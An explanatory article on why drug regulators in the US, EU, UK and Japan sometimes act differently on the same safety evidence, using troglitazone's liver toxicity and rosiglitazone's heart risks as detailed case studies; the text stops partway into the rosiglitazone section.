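# When national regulators split over withdrawing a drug on the same evidence

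## How a drug is taken off the market in the US, the EU, the UK and Japan

Drug regulators sometimes study the same evidence and act on it differently. On 23 September 2010, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended taking the diabetes drug rosiglitazone off the European market because of its heart risks. The same day, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it on sale for a restricted group of patients.

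A split occurs when two or more regulators with substantially the same evidence take different action on the same medicine. As a result, some patients keep taking a drug that officials in another country consider too dangerous, and others lose one that doctors elsewhere still prescribe. But outcomes can also differ because one country received evidence of harm earlier, or because its law gives the regulator fewer options. To tell these situations apart, readers need to know what regulators can see once a drug is on sale and what each may do about it.

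### Why harm appears after approval

A company needs a licence to sell a medicine in a territory. This licence is called a marketing authorisation, or an approval in the US. The regulator grants it based largely on clinical trials, which seldom enrol more than a few thousand people, too few to reveal a rare injury.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible rate of an injury that no patient in a trial suffered. If each patient has probability p of the injury, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. A trial in which 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no case will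 occur in a trial of that size. The company would have to treat 30,000 people for a 95% chance of at least one case.

Drugs for rare diseases reach the market after being tested in far fewer patients. The main trial of avacopan, a treatment for a group of rare diseases that inflame blood vessels, enrolled 331 people, according to the FDA's 2026 notice in the Federal Register, and only half of them took the drug. Even if none of those roughly 166 patients had a particular injury, the drug could still cause it in as many as one in 55 patients. Reports since approval suggest that avacopan may cause vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the ducts that drain the liver are destroyed. The FDA had not expected this when it approved the drug.

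A drug's harm is also hard to detect when the illness it causes is already common. If 1% of diabetic patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises the figure to 1.4%, a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group would have about 21 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the control group. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. A doctor treating one of the 21 patients can't tell whether the drug contributed to the heart attack.

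Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Their oldest method is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company voluntarily tells the authorities that a medicine may have caused harm. Such reports are good at exposing rare and distinctive injuries, and occasionally they come close to proving the cause. Among the reports on Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, the FDA noted in August 2025 that laboratory tests had found the vaccine's own strain of the virus in one person who died and in four other serious cases. Spontaneous reports cannot show how often a drug causes harm, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported and the number of people who took the drug is often a guess.

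Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each product was first withdrawn from a market. That evidence was case reports for 330 of the 462 products, randomised trials for 27, and systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, for six. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of products launched in the 1950s but 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, though only 26 products were in the later group.

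Cohort studies do give rates of injury. Researchers use insurance or hospital records to follow people who took a drug and people who did not, and count the injuries in each group. But doctors chose which patients got which drug. If they gave one drug to sicker patients, it will look dangerous, and statistical adjustment can correct only for what the records contain. Comparing two drugs for the same disease reduces this problem somewhat. One of the studies that prompted Europe's 2010 review compared elderly Americans taking rosiglitazone with others taking its closest rival, pioglitazone.

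Pooling many trials keeps the benefit of random assignment and adds up events too rare to interpret in a single trial. But most of the pooled trials were designed to measure something else, such as blood sugar, and their investigators may have recorded heart attacks carelessly or stopped before the harm had time to develop. The result can also depend on which trials are included. None of these methods settles a dispute by itself, and officials usually have to decide while the evidence still supports more than one interpretation.

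### From a warning to a revocation

The mildest response is to change the label by adding a warning or a contraindication, which tells doctors not to give the drug to a certain kind of patient. Regulators in all four territories can obtain such a change, and they often have the company send doctors a letter about it. A stronger response is to keep the drug on sale but restrict who may receive it or how. A regulator might confine a drug to patients for whom other treatments have failed.

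In the United States, the FDA imposes its strictest restrictions on a risky drug through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a programme of binding conditions. According to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article giving the FDA's perspective to physicians, though, 36 of the about 75 programmes in force in late 2014 consisted only of letters, websites and fact sheets. The other 39 required doctors or clinics to obtain certification before prescribing. For rosiglitazone, the FDA required doctors to document that each patient qualified and patients to acknowledge the risk to the heart.

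A regulator can go beyond restricting a drug by suspending or revoking its marketing authorisation. A suspension is temporary, and the regulator can lift it if new evidence is satisfactory. A revocation cancels the authorisation permanently. "Withdrawal" can mean any removal of a medicine from a market, whether an authority ordered it or the company decided on it, which causes much confusion when people compare countries.

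### Removal in the United States

American law makes it slow to remove an ordinary drug against its maker's will. Under section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must withdraw an approval on any of several grounds, but only "after due notice and opportunity for hearing". One ground is that the drug is unsafe. Another, which is easier to meet, is that the drug "is not shown to be safe" when new evidence is considered together with the old. Other grounds include a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and an untrue statement of a material fact in the application.

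The case of avacopan (Tavneos) shows the steps in the US. In April 2026 the FDA's drug centre published a notice proposing to withdraw the drug's approval, on the grounds that the company had manipulated its trial results and made untrue statements about them. The company had until 1 June to request a hearing and until 29 June to file its evidence. The FDA Commissioner then decides whether to hold a hearing and, after any hearing, whether to withdraw the approval. According to the FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, the drug would stay on the market until the company removed it or the Commissioner ordered its removal.

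The FDA can refuse a hearing when it sees no real dispute of fact, but this power may be narrowing. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), cited a recent case in which a federal appeals court overturned such a refusal, although that case concerned a decision not to approve a drug rather than a withdrawal.

In 2022, Congress set a more defined procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit while the company runs a further study. Before then, the agency had no set procedure beyond the company's right to a hearing, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). Only two such disputes had reached a public hearing by that point, over the cancer drug Avastin as a treatment for breast cancer and over Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In Vivo's *N Of 2* observed that both hearings produced overwhelming votes for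 withdrawal, and that the process gave both companies more time to sell their drugs.

If the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", section 505(e) permits immediate suspension, with an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary may not delegate this power, so the FDA can only recommend its use. According to *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*, a history of a large diabetes trial, phenformin is the only drug to have been taken off the market this way.

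Phenformin was a diabetes pill that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. According to District Judge Corcoran's *Memorandum and Order* on the case, a consumer organisation petitioned the Secretary on 22 April 1977, and on 6 May FDA staff opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings, with hearings due to begin in October. The staff estimated that the drug killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 users a year, and that between 10 and 700 people could die during the six to twelve months the ordinary process would still take. On 25 July the Secretary suspended the approvals and gave the makers 90 days to end general sale. One of the listed reasons was that sales had already stopped in Norway and Canada after patients there developed lactic acidosis.

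Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing among other things that a hazard known for so long could hardly be imminent. Corcoran disagreed, holding that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was likely during the time the normal procedure would realistically take. On that reading, the slowness of the normal procedure helps justify using the emergency power, which makes it more striking that Secretaries have left the power alone. Phenformin's death rate seems to have become a threshold. The Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/oxyphenbutazone labeling revisions requested by Heckler* reported that when Secretary Margaret Heckler later considered the painkiller phenylbutazone, the risk of death from two blood disorders fell below the range judged unacceptable for phenformin, and Heckler asked for new labels instead.

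Vaccines, blood products and other biological medicines come under a different statute and a quicker rule. The FDA Commissioner may suspend a biologics licence on "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revocation exists and creates a danger to health. The regulation *Revocation of license* (2026) includes among those grounds that a product is not safe and effective for all its intended uses. The Commissioner has delegated this power to the head of the FDA's biologics centre, so no cabinet member has to be involved. The centre's director, Vinayak Prasad, suspended the Ixchiq licence by telephone and letter on 22 August 2025, effective at 1:35 that afternoon, whereas phenformin's makers had three months.

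Companies probably don't contest most US withdrawals. Under paragraph (d) of the regulation *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* (2026), the FDA may tell a company that a problem is serious enough to take the drug off the market, and ask it to waive its right to a hearing. If the company agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval and publishes a short summary of both sides' views. The FDA's *Withdrawn CDER Product-Specific Guidances* (2026), a list of cancelled advice to makers of generic copies, gives a rough idea of how common this is. Eleven of its 16 entries cite paragraph (d), and only two record a withdrawal that the company opposed, both involving accelerated approvals. The list covers only drugs for which such advice existed, and not every company on it gave up its approval over safety.

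### Removal in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

In the European Union, committees of experts from the member states meet at the EMA to assess the evidence and make a recommendation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes a decision that binds every member state. In 2010 the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use made these recommendations. Since 2012 a separate drug safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, has usually examined such questions first. In an emergency, a national authority can also stop a medicine on its own territory and request a joint review, through a procedure called a referral.

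The committees assess the benefit-risk balance, which means whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its harms for the patients who would take it. A medicine can be suspended without an imminent hazard or a prior trial-like hearing, though the company can submit evidence, ask for a re-examination and go to the EU courts. The process can be quick. The rosiglitazone review began on 9 July 2010, eleven days after two new studies appeared, and the committee recommended suspension 76 days later. The suspension was to last until the company could identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, so the burden of proof was on the company.

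The EU again moved faster than the United States in 2026. It formally ended avacopan's authorisation in early August, as Kansteiner (2026) reported in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. In the United States, Amgen (2026), which owns the company that holds the approval, had filed the evidence for its hearing request only on 23 July.

An EMA spokesperson said in 2010 that the FDA did not have the legal power of suspension available in Europe, according to *Rosiglitazone suspended in Europe* (2010), a news item in the *British Journal of Cardiology*. This was nearly right, but American law does allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to suspend an ordinary drug if it poses an imminent hazard. European regulators, in turn, could not make patients acknowledge a drug's risk, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *FDA to limit access to diabetes drug Avandia* (2010).

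The United Kingdom followed the European Commission's decisions on centrally licensed medicines until it left the EU's system at the end of 2020. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which replaced the Medicines Control Agency in 2003, now decides for itself. It acts for ministers under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 and can vary, suspend or revoke an authorisation. The Commission on Human Medicines, an expert body, advises it, and the company has a right to make its case. The MHRA (2026) ran its own review of avacopan and announced the conclusion on 1 September, some weeks after the EU acted.

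In Japan, the Minister of Health, Labour and Welfare decides whether to revoke a drug's approval, after consulting an advisory council. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency does the scientific work. The minister can also order a company to suspend sales of a drug to prevent harm from spreading. As a milder step, the ministry can have the company send doctors an urgent safety notice, called a yellow letter because it is printed on yellow paper.

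### Three tests for a true split

Because withdrawal procedures differ so much between these markets, the fact that a drug is sold in one but not another is weak evidence that their regulators disagreed.

Regulators may appear to disagree when they had different data, and even a short gap between their decisions can matter. The FDA approved new warnings for Ixchiq on 6 August 2025, using reports received by 16 July. On 15 August its staff learned of four more serious cases, and a week later it suspended the licence. If a foreign regulator had made the earlier decision, the two agencies would have seemed to disagree, though much of the difference came from the reports received in between. The date to compare is therefore the data cut-off, not the announcement. For avacopan the gap was years. The FDA learned only in 2025 how the company had handled its trial results, so any decision made before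 then was based on different evidence.

Companies sometimes withdraw a drug before a regulator makes a decision, because of lawsuits, poor sales or the cost of a study that a regulator has demanded. If a company pulls a drug in one country and keeps selling it in another, there may be no official finding in either. Cases are harder to classify when a regulator privately presses a company to withdraw a drug. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the FDA suspended Ixchiq one day after its maker gave no sign of halting distribution voluntarily. If the maker had agreed to stop, the public record might show only a voluntary pause, even though the FDA's view of the vaccine would have been the same. It seems reasonable to count a documented request from a regulator as a decision, and to leave out withdrawals without one.

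Regulators that split over a drug may disagree about its risk or only about how to respond. Two regulators may accept the same estimate of harm but act differently because one has a safer alternative to offer its patients or a means of restricting the drug that the other lacks. More research on the drug would do little to end that kind of split, whereas a better study might resolve a dispute about the size of the risk. The written assessments are the best guide to which kind a case is. Press statements are less reliable because agencies that announce different decisions on the same day have good reason to play down a disagreement. In September 2010 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, told reporters of "substantial alignment between the agencies" on the danger of rosiglitazone, but the head of the FDA's drug centre, Janet Woodcock, defended keeping it on sale partly by citing "the scientific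 uncertainty still remaining about this drug".

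## Troglitazone: off the British market in 1997, on the American until 2000

Troglitazone was the first of the glitazones, diabetes pills that help the body respond to its own insulin. Warner-Lambert began selling it in the United States as Rezulin in March 1997. Sankyo, the Japanese company that developed it, sold it in Japan, and Glaxo Wellcome launched it in Britain that October as Romozin. It destroyed the liver in a small number of patients. Glaxo Wellcome took it off the British market after two months, but Americans could get it until 21 March 2000.

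A company ended British sales of troglitazone in 1997, and the British and American regulators did not openly take opposite positions until March 1999, so the case is not a simple contrast between a cautious regulator and a permissive one.

### The same reports, counted differently

The FDA learned of the first liver failures on 10 October 1997, when two Warner-Lambert executives telephoned Robert Misbin, an FDA diabetes specialist who had supported the drug's approval. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The Rise and Fall of the Killer Drug Rezulin* (2000), which drew on internal emails, a diary and interviews. By 3 November the agency had about 35 reports of liver injury from the United States and Japan, including one death. The FDA and the company advised doctors to test patients' livers in the first two months and every three months after that. Four weeks later the agency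 had about 150 reports, including three deaths from liver failure in Japan (FDA, 1997).

Glaxo Wellcome was studying the same foreign cases. About 5,000 people in Britain had taken the drug. *Diabetes drug withdrawn* (Laurance, 1997) reported that the company knew of 130 cases of liver damage and six deaths, all in the United States and Japan. On 1 December the company stopped British sales. The same day, the FDA announced that American doctors should test patients monthly for the first six months, and that the benefits still outweighed the risks for suitable, monitored patients.

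The two sides had similar numbers of injuries but divided them by different numbers of patients. The FDA published its 150 reports alongside the 800,000 people in the United States and Japan who had ever taken troglitazone, which gives one report for every 5,300 patients. Glaxo compared its 130 cases with the 370,000 people who had taken the drug for more than three months, or one in 2,800. The second comparison is better if the injury takes months to develop. On 26 November, Murray Lumpkin, deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, told its director, Janet Woodcock, in an email that British officials believed the deaths and serious injuries came mainly after three months of use, which made the apparent incidence "much greater than originally thought". Of the half a million Americans who had taken the drug by late October, only about 85,000 had done so for six months or more, and most of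 the others had not yet taken it long enough to show whether it was safe.

The Medicines Control Agency (MCA) already had its own view in 1997, but it is less clear whether it made a decision. Glaxo called the withdrawal voluntary. The Los Angeles Times wrote in *Britain Rejects Diabetes Pill Rezulin’s Return* that the company had acted in consultation with the agency, and according to at least one later account, the agency had requested the withdrawal.

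Warner-Lambert took advantage of this uncertainty in a letter to American doctors that day. The company (Warner-Lambert, 1997) described the British move as Glaxo's decision to "temporarily suspend marketing" and pointed out that Glaxo had experience with only 5,000 patients, while over 600,000 Americans had received prescriptions. But Glaxo had acted on the American and Japanese cases, so its small number of British patients was irrelevant. The letter also told doctors they would be "reassured to know" that the new reports did not indicate more frequent injury than before. The FDA (1999) later told Congress that its staff had not reviewed the letter, thought it understated the danger, and had asked the company to send another, which it did two weeks later.

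### Blood tests instead of withdrawal

The FDA's decision to keep the drug on sale depended on blood tests. Damaged liver cells leak an enzyme called ALT into the blood, often before the patient feels ill. If a test detects a rise in ALT and the patient stops taking the drug, the liver usually recovers.

This had worked in the trials before approval. According to the label text in *Warnings from new Rezulin package liner*, 48 of 2,510 patients on troglitazone (1.9%) had ALT levels more than three times the upper limit of normal, compared with three of 475 on placebo (0.6%). Doctors took 20 of the troglitazone patients off the drug, including two with jaundice, and none of the 20 developed liver failure. By the rule of three, though, trials of that size with no liver failures could rule out only rates above about one in 840.

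Five of the 2,510 patients had ALT levels more than 30 times the normal limit. Sidney Wolfe, a doctor at the consumer group Public Citizen, had petitioned the FDA in July 1998 to ban the drug. In *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, he argued that these five patients had recovered because trial doctors tested them often and stopped the drug at once. If ordinary doctors missed such patients and a fifth of them went on to liver failure, the rate of liver failure would be one in 2,500. The one-fifth figure was a guess, but the other numbers came from data the company had before it began selling the drug.

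Liver tests can protect a patient only if the doctor orders them and the damage develops slowly enough for a test to catch it. If the liver takes ten days to go from the first detectable rise in ALT to irreversible injury, a monthly test has about a 33% chance of falling within that window. If it takes four days, the chance is about 13%, and the doctor still has to receive the result and reach the patient in time.

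Few doctors ordered the tests. Wolfe obtained records from a teaching hospital where 91 patients had started troglitazone after the label first recommended testing. Only 36 of them had a test before starting. In another count, none of the 21 patients who began after December 1997 and stayed on the drug for at least six months had all seven tests recommended for that period, and the average was two. Nationally, FDA staff found that fewer than 1% of patients were keeping up with the tests after six months of use, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FDA Advised to Restrict Rezulin Use for Diabetes*.

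Some patients died even though their doctors did test their livers. Audrey LaRue Jones, a 55-year-old teacher, had volunteered for a National Institutes of Health (NIH) trial of whether troglitazone could prevent diabetes. Neither Jones nor any of the other 580 or so people taking the drug in the trial had the disease. Researchers monitored Jones's liver closely, but it failed and she died on 17 May 1998. The NIH dropped troglitazone from the trial within three weeks. "If the NIH couldn't protect a patient, then who could?" Misbin said later. Two patients in Warner-Lambert's trials also died of liver failure despite monitoring, one in December 1998 and the other in March 1999.

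*Troglitazone-induced liver failure* (Graham, Green and colleagues, 2003) later examined all 94 reported cases. Nineteen patients had gone from normal liver function to irreversible injury within a month. The speed of injury was unknown in the other 70 acute cases, so the share that monthly tests could have prevented remains unknown. David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who led this work, had said in 1999 that monthly tests might miss as many as 75% of liver failures (*FDA panel says Rezulin should not be used as monotherapy*, 1999), which was at the pessimistic end of what the cases allowed.

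The FDA defended its approach in a February 1999 letter to Representative Henry Waxman. It wrote that most of the deaths had occurred in patients whose doctors had not monitored them properly, so more monitoring should reduce deaths. But the letter also admitted that the FDA had no data on how many patients were getting the tests. The argument fails without that figure, because if doctors properly monitor only 1% of patients, about 99% of the deaths will occur among the unmonitored even if the tests are useless. The FDA needed to compare death rates in tested and untested patients, but had no way to do so.

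As more patients died, the FDA and the company repeatedly responded by recommending more tests. The table gives the four testing schedules and the death tolls that the Los Angeles Times listed beside them.

| Date | Liver tests recommended in the first year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 1997 | Within two months, then every three months | 1 |
| 1 December 1997 | Monthly for six months, then every two months | 4 |
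| 28 July 1998 | Monthly for eight months, then every two months | 21 |
| 16 June 1999 | Monthly for the whole year | 35 |

Alastair Wood, a pharmacologist at Vanderbilt University, compared this to putting up more and more signs at the edge of a cliff while people kept falling off, instead of building a fence.

### March 1999: London refuses, an American panel says yes

In 1998 Glaxo changed its mind and applied to bring troglitazone back to Britain with extra safety conditions, including more liver tests. The MCA refused, in a decision announced on 22 March 1999. According to Glaxo, the agency did not believe the conditions could make the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

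Four days later the FDA's advisory committee on diabetes drugs met in Bethesda, Maryland. The FDA had called the meeting after a *Los Angeles Times* series on the deaths. The 12 voting members considered whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks for three groups of patients. They voted yes for patients who also took insulin and for those who also took a sulfonylurea, an older type of pill that makes the pancreas release more insulin. One of these votes was 12–0 and the other 11–1, but newspapers disagreed about which was which. For patients taking troglitazone alone they voted no, 8–4, and advised the FDA to withdraw its approval for that use. The drug was much less effective on its own, but the danger to the liver was the same.

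Several members were uneasy. "I have almost never had a meeting here that so confounded me," said Jules Hirsch of Rockefeller University, quoted in California Healthline's *REZULIN*. Saul Genuth, a diabetes specialist advising the FDA, did not expect any testing schedule to prevent every death. He said doctors would have to accept that, in rare cases, a prescription could kill the patient or lead to a transplant. His case for the drug was more candid than the FDA's because it did not depend on the tests working. Four of the voting members had waivers for possible conflicts of interest, and the FDA did not disclose the details.

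The FDA followed most of the panel's advice. In its *New Labeling and Use Changes for Rezulin* (1999), it told doctors not to start patients on troglitazone alone and to reserve the drug for patients whose other treatments had failed. But the panel had wanted the FDA to withdraw approval for use alone. The FDA also approved a new use, in combination with both a sulfonylurea and metformin, the best-selling diabetes pill.

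March 1999 is a much better example of a split than December 1997. The MCA had formally refused a company's application, so Glaxo's preferences can't explain the result. The agencies had also been exchanging information. In September 1998 an MCA doctor asked Lumpkin for any new data showing that troglitazone had benefits other diabetes pills lacked, and in October Lumpkin's staff replied that they had no recent data of that kind. The two agencies later discussed the drug by video link. If either side had seen more evidence of harm, it was probably the Americans, since the panel heard a new and alarming analysis from Graham.

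The two agencies faced somewhat different decisions, however. The MCA was deciding whether to let a drug back onto a market where nobody was taking it, and Glaxo had to make the case. The FDA was deciding whether to take a drug away from hundreds of thousands of patients, and would have had to offer Warner-Lambert a hearing if the company resisted. A regulator could reasonably refuse to admit a drug but hesitate to remove it on the same evidence. This may explain some of the difference, but the MCA had also judged the benefits differently. According to an FDA participant in the video conference, a British official said troglitazone offered "nothing that isn't already there with other drugs".

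### One in 1,800 or one in 45,000

At the March hearing, Graham estimated that about one in 1,800 patients who took troglitazone for six months would suffer acute liver failure. Warner-Lambert put the risk at about one in 45,000. They disagreed mainly about how many cases doctors had failed to report, according to the Pink Sheet's *Glucophage AEs Not Comparable To Rezulin Liver Deaths*.

The FDA had confirmed 43 cases of liver failure, of which 28 ended in death and seven in a transplant. Graham assumed that doctors had reported only a tenth of cases, which he said was typical across all drugs, and so estimated about 430. Warner-Lambert argued that publicity and warning letters had brought reporting of the most serious cases close to 100%. Its figure matches 35 deaths and transplants among the 1.58 million people it said had received the drug. Counting 430 cases instead of 35 accounts for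 a factor of 12 in the 24-fold gap. The remaining factor of two probably arose because Graham calculated the risk for people who stayed on the drug for six months, while the company's total included people who had stopped after a few weeks.

Neither side could prove its reporting rate. Warner-Lambert had surveyed 600 doctors who prescribed the drug, and 92% said they would report a liver failure that led to death or a transplant. But doctors may not do what they say in a survey, and they cannot report a case they have not connected with the drug. The FDA's leaders leaned towards the company's view. They had told Waxman in February that underreporting was probably less severe than usual, and Woodcock distanced herself from Graham's figures after the hearing, calling them a very broad range of "best guesses".

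Robert Zerbe, a senior Warner-Lambert executive, objected that if Graham were right there would be "an epidemic of liver failure". That doesn't follow, because Graham's 430 cases over two years came to about four a week nationwide, and a doctor with 100 patients on the drug for six months would have had about a 5% chance of seeing a case.

Graham also compared the drugs using liver transplant registrations, which didn't depend on doctors reporting to the FDA. Three patients were linked to troglitazone, with 7.9 million prescriptions dispensed, and none to sulfonylureas or metformin, with about 206 million. At troglitazone's rate, the older drugs would have had about 78 patients. Three is a small number, and transplant doctors may have been quicker to blame a drug already in the news, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with Warner-Lambert's claim that troglitazone was about as risky as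 established treatments.

In a final analysis in December 2000, Graham put the rate at about one liver failure per 1,000 person-years, a person-year being one patient taking the drug for a year. The rate in the general population was about one per million. Faich and Moseley (2001), in *Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury*, counted 83 reported liver failures in 1.6 million person-years, or about one in 20,000, a twentieth of Graham's rate. They did not correct for unreported cases. Correcting for them as Graham did would raise the rate to one in 2,000, half of Graham's. Faich and Moseley had both worked as paid consultants to the manufacturer, which supplied their data. Even their uncorrected rate was about 50 times that of the general population.

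Faich and Moseley also found that reported liver failures fell from 8.3 per 100,000 person-years in the first year of sales to 2.7 in the third. They suggested that closer monitoring and better choice of patients might explain the fall. Graham thought it meant little, because doctors report fewer problems with any drug once it is no longer new. Compliance with testing was poor, so the tests probably explain little of the fall, though doctors may well have become more careful about whom they treated.

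The best evidence against Graham's estimate came three years after the withdrawal. *A cohort study of the incidence of serious acute liver injury* (Chan, Truman and colleagues, 2003) followed diabetic patients instead of relying on voluntary reports. The rate of otherwise unexplained liver failure or serious liver injury was 0.10 cases per 1,000 person-years on troglitazone, compared with 0.12 on metformin and 0.15 on insulin. The troglitazone rate was a tenth of Graham's, even though it covered a broader range of injuries. However, there were only 35 cases across all the treatments, so the troglitazone figure is based on only a few patients. LiverTox, the NIH's reference work on liver injury from drugs, still gives a tenfold range for significant injury, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 recipients.

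Graham told the 1999 panel that troglitazone could be killing as many as 1.2 to 1.7 of every 1,000 users a year. This estimate mattered partly because it was within the range that FDA staff had estimated for phenformin before its emergency removal. The company's consultant put troglitazone's figure at 0.02 per 1,000.

A regulator could decide whether to withdraw the drug without settling this dispute. A one in 20,000 chance of liver failure each year is reason enough to switch if another pill works just as well. But one in 2,000 may be acceptable for a patient whose blood sugar nothing else controls and who is otherwise likely to go blind or need an amputation. The MCA and the FDA could therefore have agreed on the risk and still reached different decisions.

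### Was troglitazone irreplaceable?

Twelve endocrinologists spoke in favour of troglitazone at the March hearing, and the Endocrine Society called its continued availability essential for some patients. Stephen Clement, speaking for the American Diabetes Association, said that no other approved drug worked in the same way and that it had been invaluable for people who could not control their blood sugar with anything else.

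Other doctors managed without it. Wolfe quoted Joseph Loewenstein, a former chairman of the same FDA committee, as saying he had not seen a single patient for whom troglitazone seemed essential. Group Health Cooperative, a Seattle health plan with about 450,000 patients, had never put it on its list of approved drugs. Metformin also helped the body use its own insulin. Troglitazone lowered blood sugar, but patients would have had to take it for years to gain any protection from blindness or amputation, and they faced the danger to the liver from the first weeks. The specialists' view rested mostly on how the drug worked and on their experience with difficult patients. If trials had shown an advantage over other pills, Lumpkin's staff would presumably have told the MCA about it in October 1998.

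Troglitazone had been sold in Britain for two months and had 5,000 users, so few British doctors had seen anyone do well on it, and few patients had to change treatment when it was withdrawn. Use in the United States had produced both the evidence of harm and a large group of doctors who wanted to keep the drug.

Commercial interests may explain some of the difference in 1997. The Pharma Letter, in *Glaxo Wellcome suspends troglitazone availability*, cited analysts who thought Warner-Lambert had more at stake because the drug's potential revenue was twice as high in the US as in Europe. Warner-Lambert's shares fell by $26.50 on the news, while Glaxo's rose. But by 1999 both companies wanted to sell troglitazone, and only Warner-Lambert was allowed to.

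FDA officials also had a stake in the drug. Lumpkin had managed its six-month review, the fastest the agency had ever given a diabetes pill, and then oversaw the response to the deaths. In May 1999 Lumpkin and Woodcock had cited the steady rate of drug withdrawals as evidence that faster approvals were not making medicines less safe. Withdrawing troglitazone would have weakened that argument. The *Los Angeles Times* emphasized this conflict but can't show that officials without it would have decided differently, and the outside panel had also voted to keep the drug.

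### The FDA changes course

On 6 January 2000 Graham presented updated figures to FDA staff, and at least five of the agency's physicians concluded that the drug should come off the market. Misbin was among those who had changed their minds. A week later Lumpkin told the staff to first assess two newer glitazones, rosiglitazone (Avandia) and pioglitazone (Actos), which the FDA had approved in mid-1999.

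In February Graham pointed to liver failures in patients who had taken troglitazone for eight to 18 months, although Warner-Lambert had maintained that the danger declined substantially after six to eight months. The company then proposed to keep selling the drug for up to two more years while it studied how often liver failure occurred. On 3 March Graham wrote to senior officials that no data showed monthly tests could prevent liver failure, and Misbin sent internal emails to members of Congress.

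On 21 March Woodcock telephoned Warner-Lambert and asked it to withdraw the drug, and the company agreed that evening. By then the FDA had linked troglitazone to 90 liver failures, including 63 deaths, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Diabetes Drug Rezulin Pulled Off the Market* (2000). The company blamed sensational media coverage. Sankyo stopped selling the drug in Japan only after the American withdrawal, according to *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives*.

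The FDA (2000) justified its decision by saying that two newer drugs offered the same benefits as troglitazone with less danger to the liver. Lumpkin later said that troglitazone had become "outmoded". By this reasoning, the FDA was right both to keep the drug in 1999 and to remove it in 2000, because patients by then had safer alternatives.

The case for keeping troglitazone on the American market had some merit. In early 1999 nobody could know whether the new glitazones were safer, because a rare liver injury would not show up until large numbers of people had taken them. Some patients had tried every other treatment without success. The FDA's advisers had voted almost unanimously for combination use after hearing Graham's estimate of the risk, which was more than 20 times Warner-Lambert's. Removing a useful drug too early also harms patients, though they are harder to count than those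 who die of liver failure.

But the argument can justify only narrow use of troglitazone, and the FDA allowed wide use for more than two years. Until June 1999, doctors could prescribe it as a first treatment to people who had never tried metformin. Even after that, the FDA relied on a label, although it knew doctors were ignoring the label's advice on testing. Doctors were still writing about 300,000 prescriptions a month when the drug was withdrawn.

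A harsher judgement is that the FDA could have reached its decision of March 2000 from the data it had in late 1997. This is largely right about the danger to the liver. The trial results already pointed to a serious risk, people had died, and British officials had noticed that the injuries were concentrated among longer-term users. The judgement is less fair about the blood tests, which were reasonable to try in November 1997. The evidence against them came later, with Jones's death in May 1998 and the compliance figures in March 1999. From then on, the FDA had little reason to believe the tests were protecting patients, and its case for keeping the drug depended on the lack of a good substitute.

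When the FDA identified substitutes for troglitazone, it had at most nine months of sales data on them and had compared them with troglitazone mainly for liver damage. That was too little time to learn much about their effect on the heart.

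## Rosiglitazone: suspended in Europe and restricted in the United States in 2010

Rosiglitazone (Avandia) was one of the two newer glitazones that the FDA recommended in 2000 in place of troglitazone. It was less toxic to the liver than troglitazone, but it made the body retain fluid, which can cause heart failure, and by 2006 there were signs that it might also cause heart attacks. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold $3.2 billion of it that year, according to the managed-care journal AJMC.

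In September 2010, the EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted it. The agencies had studied the same data, but they disagreed about whether any patient still needed the drug, and they agreed less about its danger than they said. Officials on both sides said they largely agreed about the danger and attributed the different outcomes to different legal tools.

### Earlier splits in both directions

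The FDA approved rosiglitazone in May 1999 as a first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes, alone or with metformin. The EMA's committee refused first-line use the same year, mainly because it was unsure how the drug affected the heart. The EU authorised rosiglitazone in July 2000, but only as an addition to metformin or a sulphonylurea. It also ruled out use in patients with heart failure or in combination with insulin, and required the company to commit to a long trial of the drug's effects on the heart.

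Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*, reconstructed these decisions from public documents and found the difference remarkable because the agencies had similar data. The data do seem to have been similar for first-line use, but not for use with insulin, because the FDA did not yet have the trials in which patients on both drugs developed more heart failure. Once it had them, it added a precaution to the label, and in 2001 it refused to approve the combination. Its reviewers thought that a small improvement in blood sugar did not justify the extra heart problems, and they wanted trials of more than 26 weeks showing that patients lived longer or had fewer complications. The FDA approved the combination in 2003 without any such trial.

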